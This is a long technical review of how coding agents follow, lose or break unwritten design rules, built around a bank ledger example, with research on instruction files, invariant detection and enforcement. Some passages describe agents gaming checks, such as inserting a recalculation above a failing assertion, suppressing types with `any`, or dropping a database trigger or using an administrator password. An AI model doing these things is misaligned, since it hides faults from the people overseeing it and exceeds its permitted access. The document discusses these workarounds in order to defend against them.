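A rule given to an agent in any form becomes one passage in a context that fills up with code, test output and the agent's own messages. When Dang and colleagues used a model to extract rules from projects' documentation, it lost its instructions as the context filled, so they restated the relevant part of the instructions for each source.

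Some agent programs also compress the earlier conversation to save space. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had the Qwen Code agent do this once it had used 60% of its context. Compression may remove a comment or decision record that the agent read early on, and the agent would then have to reopen the file to see it.

McMillan measured how compliance changes within a session. Most of the 1,650 Claude Code sessions, run on two TypeScript codebases, used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instruction file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. In sessions without the instruction, agents wrote 1,669 functions and never added this comment, so its presence shows the agent followed the instruction.

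On average, each further function in a session lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%. If an agent started at 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1, ten more functions would lower the odds to 4 × 0.944¹⁰ = 2.25 to 1, or 69%. The average hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Functions per session | Functions with the comment | Change in odds per further function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a health-check address | 1.0 | 82.6% | too few functions |
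| Build a button | 1.2 | 84.4% | too few functions |
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% | none detected |
| Restructure the sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% | −4.5% |
| Build an analytics page | 15.0 | 71.3% | −16.9% |

Forgetting probably isn't the whole explanation. In the analytics task, compliance in files for small interface components fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, while compliance in files for whole pages and layouts stayed high. McMillan noticed the trend only while analysing the data, so it needs an independent repeat.

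Changing the file itself made no detectable difference to compliance, which stayed between 60% and 68% whether the file had 25 lines or 500 and whether the instruction came first or last. A second file that contradicted the instruction didn't lower compliance either.

The comment differs from a design invariant because it applies to every function and leaving it out breaks nothing. The ledger rule matters only when an agent touches an entry or a balance, which may first happen late in a session. Stating the rule in a comment on the field or in a file in the ledger folder should help then, because the agent reads it just before the edit. McMillan's results can't confirm this, since the instruction was in the main file in every condition.

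### The ledger rule, written badly and well

A team that knew about the ledger's problems might write this:

```
- Keep account data consistent.
- Handle ledger errors gracefully.
- Follow existing patterns when adding ledger code.
```

Each line could lead an agent to a workaround. Change (c) catches the error and shows the stored balance. It looks consistent, because the page and the overdraft check then agree on 70, and it handles the error gracefully. Under the third line, an agent writing a second job would probably copy the import job, because that job is an existing pattern.

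A better version gives the rule, the reason for it, the one function that may change the balance, and what to do if the rule turns out to be broken:

```
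## Ledger balances

Rule: an account's stored balance must equal the sum of its entries.

Reason: can_pay() approves payments from the stored balance. If it is
wrong, we refuse good payments or let customers overspend.

Only post_entry() may change account.entries or account.balance.
Do not append to entries or assign to balance anywhere else.

If the two numbers differ:
- Do not catch LedgerMismatch, remove the comparison, or recalculate
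  the balance in the code that failed.
- Find the code that bypassed post_entry() and make it call post_entry().
- List the damaged accounts and ask before correcting them. The entries
  may be wrong too, for example if a job posted the same deposit twice.
- If you may not edit the cause, leave the error in place and report it.
```

An agent can learn from the line about `post_entry()` where new code belongs and what to search for. The reason helps with requests the rule doesn't cover. Suppose someone asks an agent to speed up the import by adding entries in bulk and updating the balances at the end of the week. The agent can tell from the reason that this won't work, because customers make payments in the meantime.

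The last part specifically prohibits changes (b) and (c) because specific prohibitions worked far better than general ones in Matter's experiments. The written invariant also lets the agent finish by reporting the fault, which matters when someone has limited the agent to the statement page. Some cases, such as pending card payments, still require judgment.

Zarzycki used language models to split the instruction files into 341,852 statements and label them, and found that 74.0% of directives came without a reason. That figure overstates the problem, because many directives, such as the command for running the tests, don't need a reason. Only 10.8% of repositories with instruction files included an incident or other evidence for any rule. The labels are uncertain, because the human check covered only 60 statements and matched the models' labels for what a statement was about only about half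 the time.

None of the experiments described here compared the same rule with and without a reason, so the case for giving reasons rests on examples like the bulk import. McMillan's instruction always came with a reason, which was that an internal code audit supposedly required it.

### Rules that the code already breaks

A well-written rule can still be wrong about the code. Ghimire and Damian compared 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects with the projects' code. They first used a program to check 41,090 statements that a particular file or folder exists, and it couldn't find 5.3% of the paths. They then inspected 180 of the missing paths by hand and found that 42% were real errors. The rest included examples and folders that exist only after the project is built. This gives an estimated error rate of 2.2% (5.3% × 0.42), compared with 3.5% for the projects' README files,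 which are written for people.

Rules about which parts of a codebase may import others were much less reliable. The researchers found 184 that a program could check, and tested each against the code as it stood when the team wrote the rule. The program reported 51 as already broken, and manual review confirmed 33, or 18% of the 184. The true number is probably higher, because the program missed a violation in five of 40 sampled rules that appeared to hold. At that rate, about 16 of the 129 rules that seemed intact were also broken.

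The teams had mostly written down the architecture they wanted rather than the one they had. In 26 of the 33 cases, every offending import was older than the project's first instruction file. One project prohibited a standard Go library, `encoding/json`, in its business code, which already imported it 107 times. All 107 imports remained at the end of the study. Another project prohibited a user-interface library with the note "we are actively removing it", and its imports of that library fell from 132 to 74.

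When code contradicts a written rule, an agent has conflicting evidence about what to do. In that Go project, for example, an agent that has to read some JSON sees a rule against the library and dozens of nearby files that use it. The rule may be out of date, it may have exceptions nobody wrote down, or the old code may be due for replacement. The right edit is different in each case. Ghimire and Damian point out that a new employee would ask a colleague, whereas an agent may choose without asking.

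*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four agents on six pairs of alternative implementations and found that, without a written rule, they tend to follow the existing code. Two of the agents also faced tasks whose intent conflicted with the existing code. They succeeded in 59 of 60 attempts when they had a written rule on which should take priority, compared with 38 of 60 when they had only code examples. A rule is therefore more useful if it also covers how to treat existing code that breaks it.

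Ghimire and Damian recommend stating the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. If the bank can't repair its import job yet, the ledger statement needs a few more lines:

```
Known exception: jobs/nightly_import.py still appends to entries directly.
This is a bug (ticket 482), not a pattern to copy. Delete this note once
the job calls post_entry().
```

The study also compared how often agents and people break such rules. After the teams wrote their rules, 7,480 commits changed files that the rules covered, and 1,728 of these showed traces of a coding agent. Five of the agent-assisted commits added a prohibited import (0.29%), compared with nine of the others (0.16%). With only 14 breaks, the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The odds of a break were 2.6 times as high in agent-assisted commits, but the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 10.2. Ghimire and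 Damian estimate that a firm answer would require about 54,000 commits.

Both percentages are low partly because they count every commit to a covered file, including commits where there was no reason to use the prohibited import. They can't be compared with the much higher violation rates in benchmarks. Some agents leave no trace, so the comparison group probably includes some of their work.

### Outdated instructions

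The opposite conflict arises when the code is right but the instruction file is out of date. Suppose the bank deletes the stored balance and makes every function add up the entries, but leaves the ledger statement in the file. An agent that trusts the file might add the stored balance back and write code to keep it updated.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) proposes adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code when the documentation disagrees with it and to list each inconsistency in their final reply. With this sentence, both agents in the experiment reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs.

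The advice to give priority to existing code could do harm when the code is wrong. In the ledger, an agent that followed it could copy the import job's direct `append()`. The instruction to report inconsistencies is useful either way, because a person can then decide whether to correct the text or the code. A team could follow the advice for ordinary conventions and state in the ledger section that the ledger rule takes priority over existing code.

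Instructions can go out of date quickly. Ghimire and Damian followed 44,732 paths, each correct when developers wrote it down, for a median of 1.7 months. In that time, 2.6% became incorrect, half of them within about 20 days. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of the outdated paths, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended. Whoever changes an invariant should therefore update its written statement in the same commit, since a later correction is unlikely.

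A wrong path is also easier to notice than a wrong rule, because an agent gets an error when it tries to open a missing file but no similar signal when it follows a rule the team has abandoned.

### Whether instruction files help agents pass tests

Studies of whether these files help seem to disagree, mainly because some counted passed tests and others checked whether agents followed the instructions in the files.

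Gloaguen and colleagues ran four pairings of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent attempted each task without a file, with the developers' file, and with a model-generated one. The researchers also tested the agents with and without generated files on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, whose projects had no developer-written files.

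The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered it by 2% on the new tasks and 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite, which could also be chance. Costs rose by 20% to 23% with generated files and by about 19% with the developers' files, because agents read more files and ran more tests. The effect on cost may depend on the setting, since Ghimire and Damian cite a study by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md files reduced agents' running time and output.

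The agents followed the instructions. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Overviews of the project's folders did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

The design of Gloaguen and colleagues' tasks helps explain why following instructions improved results so little. A model rewrote each task description to include a detailed specification, which left less for the instruction file to add. The new tests were meant to accept any solution that met the description, so a file that stopped an agent from bypassing `post_entry()` wouldn't improve the agent's score unless a test checked the balance afterwards. The researchers recommend limiting these files to requirements that the repository doesn't already state, such as specific conventions, and a tacit invariant is one such requirement.

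In a smaller study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested two agents on three Python repositories and also found no improvement in correctness, but could rule out only gains larger than 10 to 15 percentage points. Supplying the guidance selectively did reduce needless runs of the full test suite.

### Whether prohibitions work best

The evidence for prohibitions comes from *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 three times on every task in SWE-bench Verified and kept 58 tasks that it had solved once or twice. They then compared seven sets of rules with no rules. The agent solved 50.0% of the tasks without rules, and 63.8% with either rules chosen by experts or rule files picked at random from other projects. Rules meant for the wrong kind of programming (58.6%) did slightly better than rules for the right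 kind (56.9%).

Zhang and colleagues suggest that any set of rules makes the model work more carefully. But no single set differed significantly from having no rules, and the 50.0% score without rules may have been low by chance. When they ran the model without rules three more times in a second experiment, it averaged 60.3%, higher than four of the seven rule sets had scored.

Next, on 35 tasks, they removed one rule at a time from a list of 18. The success rate fell by more than 5 points when they removed any of three rules, all prohibitions: do not refactor unrelated code, do not install new dependencies, and do not modify unrelated files. It rose by more than 5 points when they removed any of four others, all of which told the agent to do something, such as "follow code style" or "handle edge cases".

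With 35 tasks, each task is worth 2.9 points. The rule against refactoring made a difference of seven tasks, but the other two helpful prohibitions made a difference of only three and two. The pattern disappears if the threshold is 10 points instead of 5. In a separate test of each rule on its own, the prohibition on new dependencies was among the worst, with the agent failing 4 of 17 tasks it usually solved. The results are a reason to try prohibitions, but they don't show that prohibitions work better in general.

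They also don't cover rules like the ledger's. Zhang and colleagues left out project-specific rules, which made up 64.9% of those they collected, because they wanted rules that could apply to any repository. Their architecture rules were general advice such as "use the repository pattern". These scored lowest of the five types tested, but the differences between types could be due to chance.

Some prohibitions could encourage workarounds. An agent told not to modify unrelated files might decide that the import job is unrelated to a crash on the statement page, and patch the page instead. SWE-bench would seldom catch this, since its tests mostly reward small, local repairs. A prohibition on changing `entries` outside `post_entry()` avoids this problem because it forbids the mistake itself rather than limiting which files the agent may edit.

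### Whether written rules improve the design

The most favourable result comes from a study that measured the design directly. In *Improving LLM-assisted code generation through the use of architectural documents*, Cervantes, Kazman and Cai (2026) gave a language model a program's requirements and a document describing its architecture. The model wrote an implementation plan and then the code, under human supervision. In three experiments on one case study, the architecture document substantially improved how well the code matched the intended design. Adding the plan also improved the program's modularity and the correctness of its main function.

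This is consistent with the finding that instruction files barely change test results. A document can improve a program's design without improving its score, because the program can pass the same tests with or without the intended layers. The model was also generating code from requirements, so it didn't have to deal with conflicting patterns in an old codebase. One case study isn't enough to estimate how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

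Ghimire and Damian describe a study of existing projects in which Cai and colleagues examined 160 changes to rules for AI coding tools. The affected code followed the rules more often after the changes. Developers may have edited the code at the same time as the rules, so agents' obedience is only one possible explanation. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* adds that some instructions can't be verified from the code an agent produces. For example, a commit doesn't show whether an agent followed an instruction to read the ledger module before editing it.

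In SWE-Shield and similar experiments, supplying a project's rules improved compliance only modestly. Do and colleagues found that written guidelines on how to work, when used alone, made several kinds of unwanted behaviour more common than no guidelines did. They think this happened because the agents were told to make careful, limited edits but still had only general-purpose tools, which could overwrite a whole file. The agents did better with a tool that could change only the body of a named function.

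## Recovering unwritten invariants from code, runs and review history

A team can write down an invariant only if somebody still knows it. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) cites Larson's concern that software development relies on oral tradition, but people change jobs too quickly to sustain it. It also reports that Ford lost critical knowledge when it tried to replace people with AI and is now trying to rehire senior engineers. If everyone who knew why ledger entries go through `post_entry()` has left the bank, the remaining evidence is in the program's runs, review comments and code history.

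### Program runs

A dynamic invariant detector runs a program and reports conditions that were true every time it checked them. Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026), in *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, compare a new detector with Daikon, the most widely used one, which Ernst and others developed earlier. Daikon works like this:

1. A recording tool runs the project's tests and saves the values of variables each time a function starts or returns.
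2. Daikon fills in a fixed library of templates, such as "x is at least 0" or "x equals y", with the variables available at each of those points. It skips comparisons between unrelated quantities.
3. It checks each candidate against the saved values and discards it if it was ever false.
4. It uses statistical tests to remove candidates that may have held by coincidence, and reports the rest.

Suppose the library has templates that compare a number with the sum of a list and with its own earlier value. A test posts +100 and −30 to an account through `post_entry()`. The import job then appends +50 directly, and the test posts another +10.

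| Candidate when `post_entry()` returns | After +100 | After −30 | After the import and +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance equals the latest entry | true | false | already discarded |
| Balance equals the sum of the entries | true | true | false (80 and 130) |
| Balance is never negative | true | true | true |
| Balance equals its old value plus the amount | true | true | true |

The true rule is still on the list after the two clean calls. "Balance is never negative" is also still there, but only because no test overdraws an account. At the real bank, a fee can take a balance below zero. More tests of the same kind would make this accidental rule look better supported.

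The third call removes the true rule, because one corrupt account is enough to reject it. The last candidate remains because `post_entry()` works correctly even when the account is already damaged. The final report therefore includes a true statement about one function and a false one about balances, but omits the rule that the overdraft check relies on. Counting failures would help, since a condition that held ten thousand times and failed once is worth investigating.

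If the tests never run the import job, the true rule stays in the report. The bank could then check that rule in production and catch the job violating it on the first night.

### Conditions proposed by a language model

Arvan and colleagues' detector, Oca, replaces the templates with a language model. The model reads a function and an outline of its class, then suggests up to five conditions for each point where the function starts or returns. Oca discards the conditions that don't compile, inserts the rest into the program and runs the tests. It reports a condition if the tests checked it at least once and it never failed.

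Oca can find conditions that none of Daikon's templates cover. For example, one function in Spring, a Java framework, converts a collection into a single value. Oca found that the function returns its input unchanged if the input already has an acceptable type, while Daikon reported only that the function doesn't change one field. On average, 28% of Oca's conditions called one of the project's own functions, which Daikon's templates can't do.

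Checking a suggested condition can disturb the program if the condition calls a function that changes data. If a test starts to fail, Oca searches for the conditions responsible and disables them. A change that no test detects can still distort the results.

To measure precision, two of the researchers judged 50 conditions from each tool without knowing which tool had produced them, and a third settled disagreements. They accepted 41 of Oca's (82%) and 12 of Daikon's (24%). The sample is small, so Oca's true error rate could plausibly be from 10% to 31%. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which is far weaker than models from late 2026.

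Arvan and colleagues also tested how many of 25 known bugs the conditions could expose. For each bug, they inferred conditions from the buggy program without using the tests that reveal the bug, then ran those tests to see whether any condition failed. A bug counted as exposed only if the condition that failed held throughout the corrected program's tests. Oca exposed nine bugs and Daikon four. Five of Oca's nine came from a single project, and in the other four projects Oca exposed four bugs and Daikon three.

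Both tools exposed a bug in a statistics library, where rounding made a sum of squared errors come out slightly below zero and broke the condition "result is at least 0". That condition has the same form as "balance is never negative" and, like it, had held on every earlier run. It is a real rule in the library because the documentation says the function returns zero in such cases.

Language models can also filter candidates. Balestra and others (2026), cited by Arvan and colleagues, had a model write tests intended to break inferred conditions. The tests eliminated up to 12% of the invalid conditions and raised precision by up to 7%, without losing valid ones. In the ledger, a test that charges a fee to an empty account would remove "balance is never negative", but a test that appends to `entries` directly would remove the true rule. To avoid tests of the second kind, the model would have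 to know how the design allows other code to use the ledger, which is the missing information.

Producing more conditions can make the output less useful. *SemLoc* (2026) used inferred conditions to find faulty lines in programs. Daikon produced 78 conditions per program and ranked the faulty line first in 3.8% of programs, while language models produced 3.4 and ranked it first in 32.2%. The models had the advantage of seeing the failing tests, whereas Daikon learned only from passing ones. However, adding Daikon's conditions to the models' own lowered one model's success rate from 38.4% to 31.1%, because many of the extra conditions failed in code unrelated to the fault.

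### Review discussions

Reviewers often explain why they object to a change, and a program run can't supply that explanation. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (2026) notes that developers often settle important design decisions in informal discussions instead of documents. Yu and colleagues built DesignHunter to extract rules from such discussions, and used it to collect the constraints in SWE-Shield. DesignHunter takes a pull request's review comments and the first and final versions of the code, and works in two stages.

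In its first stage, DesignHunter extracts individual suggestions. It splits each thread into windows of six comments, because a model tends to lose details in a thread of several hundred. For each window, the model lists the problems that reviewers raised, drops procedural requests such as "please rebase", and records each suggestion with its reason. It uses the previous window only as background.

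DesignHunter then checks whether the developer followed the suggestion. A review thread usually starts from particular lines of code, so the tool looks for changes to those lines between the first and final versions. If it finds any, a model judges whether the old code went against the suggestion and the new code follows it. For an adopted suggestion, the model also records when the suggestion applies. The tool also keeps rejected suggestions as evidence of alternatives the team considered.

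In the second stage, DesignHunter groups suggestions about the same design problem, using this score:

```
similarity = 0.8 × similarity of meaning + 0.2 × closeness in the review history
```

Closeness is 1.0 for suggestions from the same thread, 0.7 for the same review and 0.3 for the same pull request, with small bonuses for comments on the same file or close together in time. The threshold for grouping is 0.6. Two suggestions from one thread need a semantic similarity of only 0.5, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. Two from unrelated pull requests need 0.75, so a rule that reviewers have repeated for years in different words may end up as several separate constraints.

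A model then works through the groups from the smallest upwards, merging suggestions that share a purpose and separating those that don't. Each constraint in the output has a problem, one or more options, the conditions for each option, and code examples. Suppose a reviewer had once objected to a direct append in another bank job. The result might look like this:

```
Problem:    How should code outside the ledger add an entry?
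Option:     Call post_entry(), which also updates the stored balance.
Condition:  The code records money on a customer's account.
Source:     Review comment, with the code before and after the change.
```

DesignHunter produced 10,885 constraints, and two experienced developers accepted 90.4% of a random sample of 374. Matching constraints to particular issues was less reliable. Annotators kept 1,787 of 2,458 proposed matches (73%) and rejected the others because the constraint was too vague to check, lacked evidence or did not concern the issue. An agent that retrieves constraints automatically would have the same difficulty telling when a constraint applies.

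If a developer responds to a comment by changing a different file, the lines under discussion may stay the same, and DesignHunter will record the suggestion as rejected. It can also turn a reviewer's preference in one case into a general rule. The method also misses rules that nobody broke in code under review. If every developer at the bank had always used `post_entry()`, no reviewer would have needed to mention it.

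### Version history

The commit history covers code that nobody discussed, and it shows the order of changes. Suppose that four times over several years, developers at the bank replaced a direct change to `account.balance` with a call to `post_entry()`. Repeated corrections in one direction suggest a rule, even if no commit message explains it. DesignHunter's check for adopted suggestions uses the same kind of evidence on a smaller scale.

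Commit messages sometimes also give the reason, as the one for Django's revert of `distinct()` did. *Code Digital Twin* (2025) proposes turning commit messages, issue discussions and review comments into structured records of reasons and assumptions that a maintainer or model could look up. Because this is a proposal for storing such knowledge, it doesn't show how many of the recovered rules would be right.

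The main danger is treating the most common pattern as the rule. In the Go project with 107 prohibited JSON imports, for example, a program that counted imports would identify the JSON library as the project's convention. The age of the code isn't a reliable guide either. In the ledger, the newer code (the import job) is wrong, but in a project that is halfway through replacing an old design, the newer code is usually right.

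### What agents learn by exploring a codebase

An agent could also try to infer the rules by reading the code. *Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) tested this on three generated Python programs, each with 27 to 30 modules and 15 or 16 planted design rules, such as that processing stages must not import each other. The agent could take 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching for a name. After every third action, it had to write down which modules depended on each other and which design rules it had found.

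About a third of the dependencies didn't appear in import statements. Some existed only because a configuration file specified which modules to load. Sapunov scored the agents with F1, which combines the share of reported items that were correct with the share of real items that the agent found. A perfect answer scores 1.

| Agent | Dependencies (F1) | Share of dependencies found | Planted rules (F1) |
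|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.68 | 60% | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 | 50% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 37% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.32 | 21% | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.24 | 14% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.15 | 8% | 0.13 |
| Simple program that follows configuration and imports | 0.58 | 48% | 0 |

The best agents' maps were mostly accurate but incomplete. Of the dependencies Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported, 98% were correct, but it missed half of the actual dependencies. Some models also dropped correct findings from one map to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 12 correct dependencies this way, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash lost none.

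The scores for planted rules come from lenient matching, which ignored some differences in file paths and any field that the answer key left blank. Under exact matching, every model scored close to zero. All the models had scored zero before Sapunov added definitions and examples of each type of rule to the prompt. An agent may therefore never state design rules unless asked, even if it could. Every planted rule had some evidence in the code, its tests or its documentation, so the experiment didn't cover rules that leave no trace. Each model ran only once per program, and stronger models have since appeared.

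Keeping earlier maps in context helped agents find planted rules. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.74 with its earlier maps and 0.57 when it wrote only a final map, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.52 and 0.27. Gemini also found more rules when it received the whole program at once (0.70), probably because a rule about several modules is hard to recognise from a few of them. Receiving the whole program made almost no difference to the rules GPT-5.3-Codex found.

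An agent can also carry such notes from one task to the next. Jiang and colleagues' system, PRAXIS, has an agent practise development tasks in a particular domain, organises what the agent learns into a graph and supplies this knowledge in later tasks. The agent's results improved steadily with practice.

### Why a person has to confirm a rule

All these methods are limited because past behaviour shows what a program did, not what its designers meant it to do. An inferred invariant such as "balance is never negative" could reflect a strict rule, a gap in the tests, or the fact that the bank hasn't yet charged anyone a fee. More data of the same kind can't distinguish between these explanations.

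A false rule in an instruction file can do harm. An agent that reads "balance is never negative" might make `post_entry()` refuse any entry that would overdraw an account. Bank fees that overdraw an account would then fail to post, and if a job caught the error, nobody would find out.

Combining sources helps rule out candidate invariants. If balances are never negative in the runs, but an old review thread discusses how to display overdrawn accounts, the pattern is probably an accident of those runs. Agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because they aren't independent. If developers copied the import job, the same mistake would appear in the code, the test results and the history.

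People also have limited time to check candidate invariants. For Apollo, one of the projects in Arvan and colleagues' comparison, Daikon reported 59,316 conditions and Oca 1,543. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 990 hours for Daikon and 26 for Oca. Most teams would do better to start with conditions that involve the code they are about to change, or that nearly always held but failed in a few runs.

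It's easier to judge a specific case than a general statement. The bank could ask the ledger's owner, "An account holds 10 and a fee of 25 is due. Should the balance become −15?" A yes rules out the false rule. It could also ask, "The import job added an entry and left the balance unchanged. Is that a bug?" The answer determines whether the job is an exception to the rule or a violation of it.

### Saving rejected repairs with the rule they broke

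The best time to record a rule may be when someone rejects a repair, since the person who knows the rule is then already looking at a concrete case. Castle and Rubeck propose storing each rejected repair as a test case linked to the rule that it exposed. The rules themselves are in a "sketch", a document in prose and rough code that describes which changes the project permits. If the bank rejected change (b), its record might be:

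```
Case:      Import a deposit of 50 into an account holding 70, then pay 80.
Expected:  The payment goes through and the stored balance is 40.
Rejected:  The statement page adds up the entries itself.
Rule:      Only post_entry() may change an account's entries or balance.
Approved:  Ledger owner
```

The test has to check the stored balance as well as the payment. The earlier change that made the overdraft check add up the entries would also let the payment through, but it would leave the stored balance at −10.

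Castle and Rubeck distinguish two kinds of failure. If the sketch already contains the right rule, the agent has broken it and only needs to repair the code. If the case reveals a missing or mistaken rule, a person must approve the expected result and the narrowest general rule the case supports. The agent then updates the sketch and the code. It may draft the new wording but may not change the policy on its own to justify its patch.

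Before the agent sees another case, its work must pass the current test and some older ones. A capable model or a person also compares the program's output with the sketch, because the tests check only certain fields. Occasionally, an agent rewrites the program from the sketch and the project's coding conventions, without the old cases. If the new version breaks a rule, the sketch probably failed to capture it.

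They tried the method on a small synthetic application with GPT-5.4-mini. Eight of 14 prepared cases exposed a missing or mistaken rule. They then tested three versions of the program on 21 cases the agent had not seen. All three versions passed the eight earlier cases. On the new cases, a version developed by replaying all the accepted examples passed 14, the version maintained with the full method passed 16, and a fresh rewrite from the sketch passed 17. This suggests that a written rule carries over to new cases better than examples alone, but the difference is only two or three cases, and they tested only one model and one order of presentation.

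The comparison with the sketch revealed mistakes that the tests had missed. For example, the agent had added policies for empty input and for tags before any case justified them. The reviewer also made mistakes, which had to be corrected before they became policy.

### Asking the people who know

Some rules leave no usable trace, so someone has to ask about them. In interviews for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one developer said that the reasons behind some code aren't recorded anywhere and can only be learned by asking its author, which a model can't do. Some teams configured their agents to pause when they lacked such knowledge, which gave developers time to find the right colleague and turn the answer into instructions.

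Finding that colleague may be the difficult part. *Mind the Intent Gap* (2026) points out that an agent can question the person who prompted it, but that person often doesn't know the answer when the agent works for a whole team. In the ledger example, the request to fix the statement page would probably come from someone who works on the page. If the agent asked them whether imports must go through `post_entry()`, they might make a confident guess. A list of who owns each part of the system would help the agent decide whom to ask.

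Experts may also struggle to list what they know. *From Junior to Senior* (2026) therefore gave five senior engineers realistic scenarios, such as debugging or building a feature, and asked them to break the work into steps. In a follow-up survey, the engineers rated how well a task demonstrated tacit knowledge. Four gave it a 4 and one gave it a 5. The study looked for general skills that distinguish senior engineers from junior ones, so it doesn't show how many of a project's invariants such interviews would recover.

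A team could still borrow the technique by asking the ledger's maintainer to investigate a statement whose balance doesn't match its entries, since asking for a list of all the ledger's invariants might produce only the obvious ones. If the maintainer first searches for code that bypasses `post_entry()`, that reveals the rule. *Revealing the Dark Matter* (2026) argues for linking this kind of human knowledge to code, version histories and logs. For the ledger, that would mean storing the maintainer's answer with the import job's commit and the mismatched account, so that anyone who later doubts the rule can check the evidence.

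## Enforcing invariants with types, tests and external checkers

Once someone has confirmed a rule, a team can enforce it automatically. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of programs that call language models, ranks constraints by what can break them. A constraint that exists only in a prompt fails whenever the model makes a mistake. A constraint that the program checks fails only if the check has a bug, and one that removes the ability to do the wrong thing doesn't fail at all. Roughly the same ranking applies to coding agents, except that an agent with access to the whole repository can often edit the check itself.

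### Types and interfaces

The import job could damage the ledger because any code could append to `account.entries`. A stricter interface removes that ability:

```python
class Account:
    def __init__(self):
        self._entries = []
        self._balance = 0

    @property
    def entries(self) -> tuple[int, ...]:
        return tuple(self._entries)        # a read-only copy

    @property
    def balance(self) -> int:
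        return self._balance

    def post_entry(self, amount: int) -> None:
        self._entries.append(amount)
        self._balance += amount
```

The job's line `account.entries.append(50)` now fails because a tuple has no `append`. A type checker, which examines code without running it, can report the line before the job runs. Deleting the stored balance and computing it from the entries would go further, because there would be no stored value that could become inconsistent with the entries.

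Types and interfaces can restrict which values exist and which code changes them. But ordinary types can't express that one number is the sum of a list, so that rule still depends on `post_entry()` being correct. They also wouldn't detect a job that posted the same deposit twice.

An agent can get past this class by writing `account._entries.append(50)`, because the underscore marks `_entries` as private by convention and Python doesn't enforce it. In TypeScript, it can give a value the type `any`, which turns off type checking for that value. Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, compared 545 agent pull requests with 269 human ones, all of which changed types in TypeScript code. Agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request on average, and people 0.24 times. Agents also used more assertions that tell the compiler to assume a value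 has a certain type or isn't missing. The gap per line of code is probably smaller, because some agents submit much longer pull requests than people. The agents date from 2025, and one of them, GitHub Copilot, removed more uses of `any` than it added.

Suppressing a type error is sometimes reasonable. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add types to old JavaScript projects. When an agent can't fix an error without changing what the program does, it adds a comment that suppresses the error, and marks suspected bugs for a person to review. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) instructs its agent to suppress warnings one line at a time where possible, because suppressing a warning for a whole class can hide faults in code added later.

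### Database constraints

A database can enforce a rule on every program that writes to it, whatever language the program uses. Simple constraints can check single rows and links between tables, such as "every entry belongs to an existing account". The ledger rule compares one row with the sum of many others, so it needs a trigger, a procedure that the database runs whenever a table changes. The trigger could add each new entry to the account's balance, and the bank could remove every program's permission to write the balance directly. Inserting an entry would then update the balance, so the import job would become correct without any change to its code.

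The database can't enforce rules about how the code is organised or protect data that a program holds only in memory. An agent could also get around the trigger by writing a migration (a script that changes the database's structure) to drop it, or by connecting with an administrator's password. To prevent both, the bank would have to deny the agent's account permission to change the structure, keep the administrator's password out of the agent's reach, and have a person approve each migration before it runs. The trigger would then be one of the few checks that an agent can't remove on its own.

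### Assertions and contracts

Assertions can express almost any condition that code can calculate, but they only work where they run. Suppose the bank ends `post_entry()` with this line:

```python
assert account.balance == sum(account.entries)
```

The import job never calls `post_entry()`, so the assertion fails only when other code next posts an entry to the damaged account. An agent asked to fix the failure could insert `account.balance = sum(account.entries)` just above the assertion. The assertion would then always pass, and the job would keep damaging accounts. Between an import and the next posting, the overdraft check would still use the wrong balance.

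Some tools check contracts by analysing the code, which can reveal a faulty caller before it runs. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a function that reads four bytes from memory without checking that four bytes are there. The function is safe if every caller passes at least four readable bytes, but a language model may call the missing check a bug and suggest a guard. The tool instead looks for the unwritten precondition. A model proposes a contract, a solver searches for a case that breaks the function despite the contract, and the model tightens the contract until the solver finds none. The tool then checks whether every caller meets the contract, and if one doesn't, the repair belongs in that caller.

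*DafnyCert* (2026) points out that verification shows that code meets its specification, which may not capture what the programmer intended. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3 Codex had to specify that paired numbers share no common factor, but wrote only that they are not both even, so its specification accepts 3 and 6. Similarly, an agent could prove that `post_entry()` adds one entry to the list even if the function never updates the balance.

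Imperfect contracts can still be useful. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) ran CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs that violate a Python contract, on contracts written by language models. CrossHair found 14 of the 19 real bugs it was capable of finding.

### Property-based tests

An ordinary test checks one example. A property-based test states a condition once, and a tool such as Hypothesis, a Python library, tries it on many generated inputs. In this test, `import_deposit` is the part of the import job that adds one deposit:

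```python
@given(lists(tuples(sampled_from([post_entry, import_deposit]),
                    integers())))
def test_balance_matches_entries(steps):
    account = Account()
    for add, amount in steps:
        add(account, amount)
        assert account.balance == sum(account.entries)
```

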